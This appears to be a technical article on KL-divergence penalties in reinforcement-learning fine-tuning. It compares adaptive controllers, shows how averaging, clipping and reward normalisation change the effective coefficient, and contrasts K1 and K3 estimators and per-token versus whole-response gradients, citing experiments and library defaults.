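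Ziegler and colleagues used a simpler feedback rule. After each update, their controller compares the measured KL, $K$, with the target, $K^{*}$. It limits the relative error $K/K^{*}-1$ to between −0.2 and 0.2, calls the result $e$, and updates the coefficient:

$$\beta_{\text{new}}=(1+0.1\,e)\,\beta_{\text{old}}.$$

With a target of 6 nats and a measured KL of 9, the relative error is 0.5. The rule clips it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At that rate, β takes 35 updates to double.

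Such slow corrections can come too late. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) ran PPO with an adaptive controller and an initial coefficient of 0.05. Reward began to fall partway through training because the policy had moved far from the reference and the penalty dominated. Without KL control, PPO earned more reward but moved the policy much further from the reference. The paper uses this result to support its own alternative to PPO, and the drop in reward may be due more to the controller's settings than to the use of a KL target.

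*Pixelis* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images, uses a controller that also responds to accumulated past error and to how fast the error is changing. The controller has a target token-level KL of 0.15 nats, with a target range of 0.10 to 0.20, and can vary β from 0.001 to 100. The two extra terms help the KL settle faster and with less overshoot, but they leave three gains to tune instead of one, and the paper advises retuning them for models of other sizes.

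A single β for all training examples may also be too coarse. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets β separately for each example in DPO. It relies on the fact that an optimal policy for one β also gives the optimal policy for another:

$$\pi_{\beta/\lambda}\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{\pi_\beta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

The method can estimate the effect of a slightly weaker or stronger penalty by setting λ slightly above or below 1. It applies the formula token by token, which is an approximation. It needs no extra passes through the network because DPO already runs both models.

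### Choosing the target

Critics can reply that a target only replaces one arbitrary number with another. Ziegler and colleagues chose a target of 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for positive text, with the same model and continuation length. For agents with a fixed list of actions, *Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2021) cites a recommended target of 98% of the maximum entropy. With two actions, a policy that meets this target in every state picks the better one only 58% of the time. The paper's method starts at the maximum and lowers the target whenever the policy's entropy settles near it, so it needs a rule for how fast and how far to lower the target.

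A sensible KL target also depends on the task. To pass every time on a pass/fail task, a policy needs a KL of at least $-\log p$ nats, where $p$ is the reference's pass rate. That is 0.69 nats if the reference passes half the time, 2.30 if it passes 10% of the time and 4.61 if it passes 1%. With a limit of 3 nats, the best policy on the 10% task never reaches the limit, so the coefficient falls to zero. Ziegler and colleagues' controller would keep lowering β in the same situation, because it treats a KL below the target as an error.

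Like coefficients, KL targets depend on the action decomposition. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) uses the same controller but computes the KL per token and doubles the gain to 0.2. A target of 6 nats for a 24-token continuation averages 0.25 nats per token, so copying 6 into the token-level formula would allow 24 times as much divergence. The per-token target in *Pixelis* allows 3 nats over 20 tokens and 150 nats over 1,000. Choosing which KL figure to match across settings is a separate problem.

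Two runs can reach the same KL target and still get different rewards. In a test with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues compared their policies with an estimate of the best possible reward at each KL. After 2 million training samples, the policies still fell significantly short of it, but longer training mostly closed the gap.

Most developers no longer use adaptive controllers. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes how an early version of PPO doubled or halved β to keep the KL divergence near a target, while current practice favours a small fixed β or no KL penalty. A widely used training library has deleted its adaptive controller. A team that trains on one kind of task can find a good coefficient with a sweep, as the InstructGPT team did, so it has little reason to automate the choice.

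Lambert's team tested a small KL penalty on an agent that works in a computer terminal. The penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets the penalty coefficient β to 0. He argues that the main danger in such long tasks is that the policy drifts from the version that generated the training samples. A target for distance from the original model would not control that drift.

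## What summing or averaging does to a fixed coefficient

A developer who keeps β fixed still has to know what else the training code multiplies. Suppose each update moves the model's weights in the direction

$$c_R\,\nabla\mathbb{E}[r]\;-\;\beta\,c_K\,\nabla\mathrm{KL},$$

where $r$ is the raw reward and KL is the total over the response or the denoising chain. The factors $c_R$ and $c_K$ collect all the averaging and rescaling that the code applies to each term. Taking $c_R$ outside gives

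$$c_R\Big(\nabla\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\frac{c_K}{c_R}\,\nabla\mathrm{KL}\Big).$$

The bracket is the gradient of the standard objective with a KL coefficient of $\beta c_K/c_R$, so $\beta c_K/c_R$ is the effective coefficient. The $c_R$ in front only changes the size of the update. Averaging therefore changes the trade-off between reward and KL only if it scales the two terms by different factors.

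*Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) trains a small model to answer questions in languages such as Thai and Korean from English passages, with a larger teacher model as the reference policy. Its objective multiplies the reward by $1-\alpha$ and the penalty by $\alpha$, so the effective coefficient is $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, which is 0.11 when $\alpha$ is 0.1 and 9 when $\alpha$ is 0.9.

In *Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a setting $c$ that multiplies the reward term by $c$ and the KL term by $c^2$. Doubling $c$ therefore doubles the effective KL coefficient. Also halving the KL coefficient restores the original balance but leaves the whole loss twice as large. With plain gradient descent, halving the learning rate cancels this doubling. AdamW, the optimiser they use, mostly cancels it automatically because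 it rescales gradients by their recent size.

Clipping can change $c_R$ during training. GRPO clips the reward term but not the penalty, so a clipped token contributes only to the KL gradient. Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, considers a clipped share of 5% to 30% healthy. If clipping removes a fifth of the reward gradient, $c_R$ falls to 0.8 and the effective coefficient rises by 25%.

The rule compares only the sizes of the two terms. It takes for granted that the code computes the right KL gradient.

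### An averaged penalty on a whole-response reward

The objective in *Distill Where the Student Goes* subtracts β times the average token-level KL from the reward for the whole response. For a response of $L$ tokens, $c_R=1$ and $c_K=1/L$, so the effective coefficient is $\beta/L$. With a reward between 0 and 1, the upper bound on the optimal policy's total KL is $L/\beta$, compared with $1/\beta$ if the token-level KL were summed.

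| Penalty with β = 0.05 | Effective coefficient | Ceiling on total KL |
|---|---|---|
| Summed, any length | 0.05 | 20 nats |
| Averaged over 200 tokens | 0.00025 | 4,000 nats |
| Averaged over 8,000 tokens | 0.00000625 | 160,000 nats |

Both averaged ceilings allow 20 nats per token, which is so high that they rule out almost nothing. A policy could reach 20 nats per token by choosing, at every position, a token to which the reference gives a probability of about one in 500 million.

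The optimal policy usually stays far below the ceiling. It never moves more than 2.30 nats from the reference on the earlier task that the reference passes 10% of the time. The weaker penalty matters more when a high reward requires a very unlikely response. Suppose an exploit earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and the reference writes the exploit with probability $e^{-50}$, or about twice in $10^{22}$ responses. Under the summed penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the exploit by $e^{20}$, which leaves them at $e^{-30}$. Under the penalty averaged over 200 tokens, it multiplies them by $e^{4000}$, so the policy uses the exploit practically every time.

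If responses vary in length, each has its own effective coefficient, and no single β describes the optimum. The policy may also be able to reduce an averaged penalty by writing longer responses. For example, a 200-token response with a total KL of 10 nats averages 0.05 nats per token. Adding 800 tokens that follow the reference exactly lowers the average to 0.01, but the total stays at 10 nats.

### GRPO divides both terms by length

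GRPO's penalty also has a factor of $1/L$, but so does its reward term. At the first update after sampling, the direction for one response is

$$\frac{1}{L}\Big[A\sum_{t}\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\beta\sum_{t}\nabla\mathrm{KL}_t\Big],$$

where $A$ is the response's advantage and $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is the token-level KL at position $t$. The factor $1/L$ is outside the bracket, so it cancels from the ratio. In the earlier 1,000-token example from *DeepSeekMath*, each token's penalty had a weight of 0.00004, but its reward term has a weight of 0.001, so the ratio is still 0.04.

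This is easy to miss in the objective as written. Before the first update, the policy's probability ratios all equal 1, so the reward term averaged over $L$ tokens is just $A$, and the objective looks like a full-strength reward minus an averaged penalty. The $1/L$ on the reward appears only after differentiating, when it multiplies the gradient of each token's ratio.

The written objective in *Distill Where the Student Goes* has an effective coefficient of $\beta/L$, but the paper's training procedure adds the averaged penalty to a GRPO loss. If that loss also averages the reward term over tokens, as the original GRPO does, the effective coefficient no longer shrinks as responses get longer.

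Dividing by length changes how much one response counts relative to another. Lambert compares three averaging rules on a batch with one response of 5 tokens and one of 10. The table gives each token's weight in the batch loss, which includes the division by two if the rule averages over the two responses.

| Averaging rule | Token in the 5-token response | Token in the 10-token response |
|---|---|---|
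| Within each response, then over responses (GRPO) | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| Over all tokens in the batch (DAPO) | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Division by a fixed maximum of 10 tokens (Dr. GRPO) | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Lambert warns that the first rule can bias a model away from long responses, and that the second can favour verbose ones because long responses contribute more of the gradient. The direction of the first rule's bias depends on the sign of the advantage. Short correct answers get a stronger push up per token than long correct ones, but long wrong answers get a weaker push down per token than short wrong ones.

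Under the first rule, the cancellation can fail across responses of different lengths. Suppose the model learns a habit that earns reward in 200-token answers and also appears in 8,000-token answers, where it adds KL but no reward. The reward gradient is weighted by 1/200 and the KL gradient by 1/8,000, so the effective coefficient for this habit is β/40, compared with β under either of the other two rules.

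### Dividing rewards by their spread

Lambert's GRPO code divides rewards by their group's standard deviation, $s$, before adding the KL term, so the division affects only the reward. That makes $c_R=1/s$ (apart from the shared factor of $1/L$), and the effective coefficient is $\beta s$.

With this division, β is the penalty per nat of KL, measured in standard deviations of reward. Doubling every reward also doubles $s$, so the policy stays the same without any change to β. But $s$ also depends on how hard the question is. For a pass/fail reward with a pass rate of $p$, $s$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in a large group.

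| Pass rate | Standard deviation $s$ | Effective coefficient at β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.020 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.012 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.004 |

The penalty is weakest on questions that the model almost always fails or almost always passes. But when every response in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero, and only the KL term moves the policy.

Because $s$ changes as the policy improves, the penalty can stop restraining it. Take the task that the reference passes 10% of the time, and assume very large groups and the exact KL gradient. Training settles where the push from the reward equals the push from the penalty:

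$$\frac{1}{s}=\beta\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{0.1}{0.9}\right).$$

With β = 1, the two sides balance at a pass rate of about 45%, where $s$ is close to 0.5, so the result matches that of an ordinary penalty with β = 0.5. With β = 0.5, they never balance. Once the pass rate exceeds 50%, each further increase lowers $s$, which weakens the penalty and lets the pass rate rise again, until the policy almost always passes. An ordinary penalty with β = 0.25 would have stopped the policy at a pass rate of 86%. On this task, the policy ends up almost always passing for any β below about 0.70.

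If the code subtracts the penalty from the reward before standardising, it divides both terms by the same number and the effective coefficient stays at β. Lambert's PPO code works in this order, so scaling the advantages across the batch later doesn't change the balance between reward and penalty. Near the optimum, however, all responses have nearly the same penalised reward, so standardising within a group divides by a number close to zero and magnifies the remaining noise.

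Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation* lists options to scale rewards by the standard deviation of each group (the default), by that of the whole batch, or not at all. It notes that Dr. GRPO recommends not scaling, to avoid a bias related to difficulty. Scaling by the batch's standard deviation gives every question in the batch the same effective coefficient, although that coefficient can still change from batch to batch. Wu and colleagues get a similar result for image and video generators by dividing by the largest group standard deviation in the batch.

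### Denoising steps and image dimensions

Flow-GRPO's objective averages both the reward term and the KL penalty over the $T$ denoising steps, so $c_R=c_K=1/T$ and the number of steps cancels in the effective coefficient. If only the penalty were averaged, the effective coefficient would be $\beta/T$.

Increasing the number of training steps from 10 to 40 therefore leaves the effective coefficient at β. The total KL for a given change in velocity also stays about the same, because the KL per step shrinks as the steps get shorter. Averaging only one of the two terms gives a very different result.

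| Treatment of the two terms, β = 0.04 | Effective coefficient, 10 steps | Effective coefficient, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Both summed, or both averaged | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Only the penalty averaged | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Only the reward term averaged | 0.4 | 1.6 |

These figures apply only if the code computes the true per-step KL. Some code penalises a related quantity that depends differently on the length of the step. If it penalises the squared difference between the two models' velocities, each step adds the same penalty however short it is, and going from 10 steps to 40 quadruples the effective coefficient. If it penalises the squared shift in the next image's mean without dividing by the variance of the noise, the same increase in steps cuts the effective coefficient to a quarter. verl-omni, a training library for image generators, has a setting that controls this division for one of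 its methods, so a threshold tuned with the setting on would be in the wrong units with it off.

Another option in the library, described in verl-omni's *GRPO-Guard*, divides each step's loss by the step's length, $\Delta t$, to even out the gradients. If the division applies to both the reward and KL terms, their relative weight within each step doesn't change. If it applies only to the reward term, the effective KL coefficient becomes $\beta\Delta t$, and going from 10 to 40 steps cuts it to a quarter.

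An image also has many dimensions (a generator might represent one as 65,536 numbers), and the log-probability of a denoising step sums a contribution from each. Wu and colleagues follow Flow-GRPO in averaging the log-probability over all $D$ dimensions, and they average the KL the same way. The reward gradient and the KL gradient both shrink by a factor of $D$, so the effective coefficient is still β at the first update after sampling. If the code averaged only the KL, a β of 0.04 would give an effective coefficient of about 0.0000006.

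The averaging still matters for anyone reading a training log. An average KL of 0.0001 per dimension looks negligible, but summed over 65,536 dimensions it comes to 6.6 nats for a single step and 66 nats over ten such steps.

Wu and colleagues then add weights that do not cancel. Their generators use only four denoising steps, and the same change in velocity produces much more KL at some steps than at others. They measure this sensitivity with a factor $G$, defined so that the per-step KL is $\tfrac12G^2$ times the squared change in velocity. They multiply the reward term by $c/G$ and the KL term by $(c/G)^2$, so the effective coefficient at each step is $\beta c/G$.

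With four evenly spaced steps, the paper's formula gives $G$ = 0.33, 0.71 and 1.41 for the first three, and the last step has no randomness. With the paper's settings of β = 0.0003 and $c$ = 0.5, the effective coefficients are 0.00045, 0.00021 and 0.00011, so one nat of KL is penalized about four times as heavily at the first step as at the third. The weights make the penalty for a given change in velocity equal across steps, which requires the penalty per nat to differ.

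Matching coefficients between two image generators therefore depends on the spread of rewards as well as the number of steps. *When Rubrics Fail* (Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu et al., 2026) trained a model to show people wearing different clothes, with a KL weight of 0.1 and 30 sampling steps. Flow-GRPO used 0.04 and 10 steps for its GenEval task. If both average the two terms over the same steps and dimensions, the step counts cancel, but the spread of rewards still matters. In one group of eight images from the clothing task, the rewards fell into two clusters between 0.199 and 0.852, with a standard deviation of about 0.25, so that group's effective coefficient would be about 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. GenEval scores lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation is at most 0.5 and Flow-GRPO's effective coefficient is at most 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02.

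### Does a sum tie the penalty to length?

*Distill Where the Student Goes* argues for averaging the penalty over tokens. For a response of $L$ tokens, the sum is $L$ times the average, so the paper treats a summed penalty with a fixed β as having strength $\beta L$. It concludes that summing makes the penalty depend on output length and can favour short answers, while averaging makes β easier to tune across models and data sets.

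The opposing argument starts from the standard objective, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give in *S2T-RLHF* with one KL over the whole response. By the chain rule, this KL is a sum over tokens. *Distill Where the Student Goes* itself derives the formula for the optimal policy only for the summed penalty.

If a policy differs from the reference by an average of 0.01 nats per token, a penalty summed over tokens subtracts more from a whole-response reward than an averaged penalty with the same coefficient.

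| | 200 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Total KL | 2 nats | 80 nats |
| Summed penalty, β = 0.05 | 0.10 | 4.00 |
| Averaged penalty, β = 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Averaged penalty, β = 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The summed penalty is 40 times as large for the long response, consistent with the argument for averaging. But the total KL is also 40 times as large, so each nat adds 0.05 to the penalty at both lengths. In the paper's phrase, $\beta L$ is the price of one nat of average KL. This price grows with length because one nat of average KL is a larger total change in a longer response.

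Switching from a sum to an average without changing β almost removes the penalty at both lengths. The last row gives a fairer comparison, because its averaged β is 200 times larger and the two penalties therefore match for 200-token responses. For 8,000-token responses, the averaged penalty is then only 0.00125 per nat.

With a reward between 0 and 1, the summed penalty limits the optimal policy's KL divergence to 20 nats per response. That is an average of 0.1 nats per token over 200 tokens but only 0.0025 over 8,000. The averaged penalty with β = 10 allows 0.1 nats per token at either length, or up to 800 nats over 8,000 tokens. A developer who expects small differences at every token, such as a change of tone, might prefer this per-token limit. When a few choices decide the outcome, a limit that grows with length allows more divergence than the task needs.

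The paper also argues that an average still limits the total, since the total KL is at most the maximum length times the expected average. This is true, but the limit soon becomes too loose to restrict how much the expected reward can change. The paper uses a standard inequality showing that the expected value of a reward between 0 and 1 can differ between two policies by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. At 0.01 nats per token, the total reaches 2 nats after 200 tokens and the bound reaches 1, the full range of the reward.

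The concern that a summed penalty favors short answers, which *DeepSeek-R1* also raises, applies when the penalty is part of the reward. The method in *Distill Where the Student Goes* instead differentiates the KL at each position and ignores later tokens, so even a summed penalty would not reward early stopping.

GRPO's loss divides by response length, but it belongs with the summed penalty in this comparison because it divides both the reward term and the KL term. One nat of KL therefore offsets $\beta s$ of reward in a 200-token response and the same amount in an 8,000-token response with the same $s$. This means GRPO does not give developers a fixed KL budget per token.

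### Converting a coefficient

The table applies the rule to common ways of combining the two terms. $L$ is the number of tokens, $s$ the standard deviation of the rewards, $T$ the number of denoising steps and $D$ the number of dimensions.

| Treatment of the two terms | $c_R$ | $c_K$ | Effective coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed penalty subtracted from the reward | 1 | 1 | β |
| Averaged penalty subtracted from the reward | 1 | $1/L$ | $\beta/L$ |
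| Reward term and penalty both averaged over tokens | $1/L$ | $1/L$ | β |
| Reward term averaged, penalty summed | $1/L$ | 1 | $\beta L$ |
| Penalty subtracted, then the result divided by its own standard deviation | $1/s$ | $1/s$ | β |
| GRPO: rewards divided by $s$, then both terms averaged | $1/(sL)$ | $1/L$ | $\beta s$ |
| Both terms averaged over steps and dimensions | $1/(TD)$ | $1/(TD)$ | β |
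| Only the penalty averaged over steps and dimensions | 1 | $1/(TD)$ | $\beta/(TD)$ |

To move a coefficient from one setting to another, a developer chooses the new value that makes the last column equal in both. For example, a team might use a summed penalty in the reward with β = 0.02. If it switches to GRPO on questions where $s$ is about 0.3, the matching coefficient is 0.02/0.3 ≈ 0.067. If it switches instead to an averaged penalty subtracted from the reward, with responses of about 1,000 tokens, the matching coefficient is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20.

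Dividing image rewards by $s$ adds the same factor of $s$ as in the GRPO row. The conversion equalises only the penalty per nat of KL, so the two settings can still have different gradients. Both $s$ and $L$ will probably also change during training.

### Library defaults

Most libraries no longer use GRPO's original averaging rule. The *TRL documentation* explains that TRL, Hugging Face's reinforcement learning library, does not divide by each response's length because doing so introduces a length bias. verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* warns that the original rule may be unstable for long chains of reasoning, and all of verl's GRPO example scripts average over tokens instead.

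| Library | Default averaging of the loss | Default KL penalty in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| TRL | Over all tokens, not within each response | None (β = 0) |
| verl | Over all tokens (called "token-mean") | Off, with a coefficient of 0.001 if turned on |
| Unsloth | DAPO's rule, over all tokens | Not a fixed part of the averaging rule |

Swift's *Loss Types* defines the DAPO rule as dividing by the total number of tokens across all training machines. Every token in a batch therefore gets the same weight, even when one machine receives the longer responses.

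The effective coefficient depends on whether the penalty goes through the same average as the reward term. It does in TRL, where Hugging Face's formula puts both terms inside the same sum over tokens. The verl code reproduced in *PPO GRPO GSPO DAPO的Loss计算与代码实现*, a Chinese-language guide, also uses one averaging setting for both. A developer can therefore switch averaging rules in either library without rescaling β, although the switch changes how much long responses count.

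The verl documentation recommends turning on the KL loss for GRPO, and its *Config Explanation* gives a coefficient of 0.001 with a low-variance estimator. Hugging Face uses the same value in a recipe modelled on DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with responses of up to 32,768 tokens. With a pass/fail reward divided by its group standard deviation, 0.001 gives an effective coefficient of at most 0.0005, which corresponds to a ceiling of at least 2,000 nats. If a developer instead subtracted an averaged penalty from the raw reward, the effective coefficient would be 0.00000003 for a 32,768-token response.

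## Whether a penalty should count a choice's effect on later tokens

Two penalties with the same effective coefficient can still train different policies, because code can differentiate the same KL in different ways. The main disagreement is over whether an early token's gradient should include the KL of later tokens. It does under a whole-response penalty but not under GRPO's penalty.

### The two gradients

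Let $\pi_t$ and $\pi_{\text{ref},t}$ be the probabilities that the policy and the reference give to token $t$ after its prefix. Write $\ell_t$ for the token's log-ratio and $g_t$ for the gradient of its log-probability:

$$\ell_t=\log\big(\pi_t/\pi_{\text{ref},t}\big),\qquad g_t=\nabla\log\pi_t.$$

A change in the model's weights alters both the log-ratio of each response and how often the policy writes that response. The change in log-ratios averages to zero, because probabilities always add up to one. Only the change in frequency contributes:

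$$\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\Big(\sum_s \ell_s\Big)\Big(\sum_t g_t\Big)\Big].$$

Multiplying this out pairs every log-ratio with every token. As noted earlier, the log-ratios of the tokens before $t$ add only noise to that token's gradient. Dropping them gives the whole-response gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t\Big(\sum_{s\ge t}\ell_s\Big)g_t\Big].$$

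If the code instead differentiates the token-level KL at each position and adds up the results, it gets the local gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t \ell_t\,g_t\Big].$$

The coefficient of $g_t$ is the penalty assigned to token $t$. The whole-response penalty assigns each token the sum of the log-ratios from its own position to the end of the response, while the local penalty assigns it only its own log-ratio. Tang and Munos conclude that a token-level loss gives at best part of the gradient of the sequence-level KL, even when each token's own gradient is correct.

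DPOK omits the same effect for images. The exact gradient of its summed penalty includes a term for how each denoising step changes the KL of later steps, but DPOK drops that term to save computation. The penalty on a step therefore depends only on how far apart the two models' predictions are for the current noisy image. The path KL of the resulting policy is still an upper bound on its marginal KL, but training does not follow the exact gradient of that bound.

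### Equal rewards, different routes

Suppose a response can open with token A or token B. The reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and both lead to the same reward. After A, the policy and the reference agree completely, but after B they diverge by a fixed 1 nat.

At even odds, the local penalty charges both tokens $\log(0.5/0.5)=0$, so nothing changes. The whole-response penalty charges 0 to A and 1 to B, so training makes B less likely until the two charges are equal. If $p$ is the probability of B, that happens when

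$$\log\frac{1-p}{0.5}=\log\frac{p}{0.5}+1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e}=0.269.$$

Both charges are then 0.380. The answer does not depend on the coefficient β, because the rewards are equal and only the KL is left to minimize. β affects only how quickly training reaches that answer.

This kind of difference can arise when the reference is less likely to succeed on one route than on the other. Suppose the reference opens with A and B equally often, and always reaches the right answer after A but only 36.8% of the time (1 in $e$) after B. A policy that always answers correctly must then have a KL divergence of at least 1 nat from the reference after B. Among the reference's correct answers, 26.9% open with B. The whole-response penalty keeps B's share at 26.9%, while the local penalty lets the policy use B half the time.

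The gap grows as the route gets harder. The table uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer and β = 0.05, which is small enough that the policy almost always answers correctly on either route.

| How often the reference succeeds after B | Probability of B, whole-response | Probability of B, local | Total KL, whole-response | Total KL, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36.8% | 0.269 | 0.5 | 0.38 nats | 0.50 nats |
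| 1 in 22,000 | 0.00005 | 0.5 | 0.69 nats | 5.0 nats |

In the second row, the same coefficient leads to seven times as much total KL under the local penalty as under the whole-response penalty. The reference passes half the time on this task, so total KL at the whole-response optimum never exceeds 0.69 nats, a limit that doesn't apply under the local penalty.

For a policy that can represent any distribution, the local penalty leads to

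$$\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,\exp(\bar r_t/\beta),$$

where $\bar r_t$ is the expected reward when the current policy finishes the response after token $y_t$. The whole-response optimum has the same form, except that it first subtracts β times the expected KL of the later tokens from $\bar r_t$.

Whether B should have the lower probability depends on the route. It could be an ingenious proof that the reference rarely completes, which is the case Zhang and Ba have in mind, or a trick that fools the checker. The local penalty still acts on each unusual token within the trick, but it doesn't discourage the policy from choosing the opening that leads there.

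### What differentiating an estimate leaves out

In practice, code estimates the KL penalty from sampled tokens, and differentiating that estimate can fail to give even the local gradient. Automatic differentiation holds the sampled tokens fixed, so it computes how the estimate changes for those tokens but leaves out how the weights affect which tokens the policy samples. Putting the estimate in the reward instead captures the change in sampling but treats the estimate as a constant.

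For K1, the whole gradient comes from the change in sampling, so K1 gives the exact gradient on average in the reward and zero on average in the loss. For K3, each placement captures only part of the gradient. The part captured in the loss is the gradient of the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, at each token.

Tang and Munos call this regularising effect incidental, because it comes entirely from the correction that K3 adds to reduce noise. To show this, they multiply the correction by a number λ:

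$$-\log w_t+\lambda\,(w_t-1).$$

This estimates the reverse KL correctly for any λ, but its derivative is λ times the forward KL gradient. Setting λ to 2 would double the penalty on the policy without changing the average KL estimate for any given policy.

The yes/no example shows how much the estimate and its placement matter. The policy gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, and the reference gives it 0.5. The table lists the average pull on the log-odds of "yes" at one token with β = 1. A positive number means the pull is toward the reference.

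| Estimate and placement | Pull toward the reference |
|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.198 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 |
| K3 in the reward | −0.202 |
| K3 in the loss | 0.400 |
| K3 in both | 0.198 |

Putting K3 in the reward pushes the policy further from the reference. It subtracts 2.39 for a "no" and only 0.14 for a "yes", so "no", which the policy already produces too rarely, becomes rarer. Putting K3 in the loss pulls the policy in the right direction, but twice as hard as the exact gradient. This ratio grows as the policy moves away from the reference. When the policy says "yes" with probability 0.55, both pulls are 0.050. At 0.99, the exact pull is 0.045 and the K3 pull is 0.49, about eleven times as strong.

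The two directions also have different optimal policies. If the whole output is a single choice, Tang and Munos show that a forward KL penalty leads to

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{c-r(y)},$$

where $c$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. On the task that the reference passes 10% of the time, this gives the following pass rates.

| β | Optimal pass rate, reverse KL | Optimal pass rate, forward KL |
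|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.232 | 0.316 |
| 0.5 | 0.451 | 0.585 |
| 0.25 | 0.858 | 0.782 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.911 |

The forward penalty is the more permissive of the two at a high β, but at a low β it is stricter because it becomes very large when the policy stops producing something that the reference produces. So no single factor converts one penalty's β into the other's.

Tang and Munos tested these predictions on a toy problem with 100 possible outputs. When they minimised only the KL, using K1 in the loss made the KL grow, probably because the updates were pure noise and the policy drifted. When they added a reward, using K3 in the loss led towards the forward KL optimum. Taking more samples per update brought the correct estimate closer to the reverse KL optimum but did not bring K3 closer.

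For responses longer than one token, K3 in the loss does not match any sequence-level KL. The sequence-level forward KL averages over prefixes sampled from the reference, whereas training uses prefixes sampled from the policy.

Simple changes to the code give a correct reverse KL gradient. One is to differentiate half the squared log-ratio, whose value is a biased estimate of the KL but whose gradient is correct. Whether this counts later tokens depends on what the code squares. For two tokens, squaring the log-ratio of the whole response gives

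$$\tfrac12(\ell_1+\ell_2)^2=\tfrac12\ell_1^2+\tfrac12\ell_2^2+\ell_1\ell_2.$$

The product $\ell_1\ell_2$ carries the effect of the first token on the second. If the code squares each log-ratio separately, that product is missing and the result is the local gradient. A penalty in the loss can therefore count later tokens too, if the code squares the sum of the log-ratios.

Zhang and Ba correct the gradient differently, by multiplying a token's estimate by $\pi/\mathrm{sg}(\pi)$, the policy's probability for that token divided by the same probability treated as a constant. The ratio always equals 1, but its derivative adds back the missing part of the gradient. With K3, this changes the forward KL gradient into the local reverse KL gradient.

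### Evidence for counting later tokens

Shah and colleagues tested both estimates in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. A program checked the answers, and responses could have up to 1,024 tokens. They sampled five responses to each problem, used a leave-one-out baseline, and set β to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1.

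| Set-up | Result |
|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Unstable at two of the four values of β for Qwen and three of the four for Llama |
| K3 in the reward | Partial or complete collapse at every β, for both models |
| K3 in the loss | Stable |

K1 in the loss should have the same effect as no penalty, and it did in the stable Qwen runs. Shah and colleagues suggest that K1's noise made the other runs unstable. When they made four updates on each batch of responses instead of one, Qwen collapsed at every β they tried.

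These failures are little evidence on whether a penalty should count a choice's effect on later tokens, because K3 in the reward counts that effect correctly. Each later K3 term averages to the token-level KL at its position. The error is in the penalty for a token's own divergence, which has the wrong sign in the yes/no example.

The comparison between the two stable set-ups is more relevant. At β = 0.05, the models trained with K1 in the reward scored higher than those trained with K3 in the loss. Shah and colleagues tested the models on two sets of maths problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test.

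| Model | Relative gain on maths | Relative gain on science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

These are relative gains, so a rise from 50% to 53.1% would count as a 6.2% gain. Qwen's larger gain was outside maths, while Llama's was in maths.

K1 in the reward also did better in highly asynchronous training, where the responses come from older versions of the policy. None of the four set-ups gives an exact sequence-level gradient in this case. The experiment used a β of 0.005 and responses of up to 4,096 tokens. Training was unstable without a penalty, but both K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss stabilised it.

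Shah and colleagues also trained Qwen for 150 steps at β = 0.1 with each estimate in both the reward and the loss, which makes the gradient exact on average for either estimate. K1 in the reward alone did best on maths, and K3 in both places did best on the science questions. Every version whose gradient is exact on average beat K3 in the loss alone, which makes it less likely that the original gains came from something peculiar to K1.

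This comparison does not show that counting later tokens caused the gains, because moving from K3 in the loss to any of the exact versions also changes the direction of the KL. The move can change the strength of the penalty too, since K3 in the loss penalizes the policy much more strongly once it gives a token a probability near 1 and the reference gives that token a probability well below 1. Raising β lowered scores for both models, so part of the gain could come from a weaker penalty.

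Shah and colleagues examined the trained Qwen models for an explanation of the difference in scores. Using K3 in the loss kept the forward KL lower, and using K1 in the reward led to lower entropy. They write that neither observation directly explains the difference.

### Evidence for leaving them out

Zhang and Ba give the opposite advice for reasoning models and for agents that use tools. In their main maths experiment, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems and replaced a frozen reference with a moving average of the policy's weights. Accuracy rose from 50.8% to 53.9% on OlympiadBench, and from 50.3% to 52.8% on average over six test sets. But both runs used a local penalty, so the experiment is evidence only for the moving reference.

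The evidence on later tokens comes from the search-engine task described earlier.

| Training method | Reference | Penalty | Average accuracy on seven data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9% |
| WARP | Moving average | Whole-response | 10.6% |
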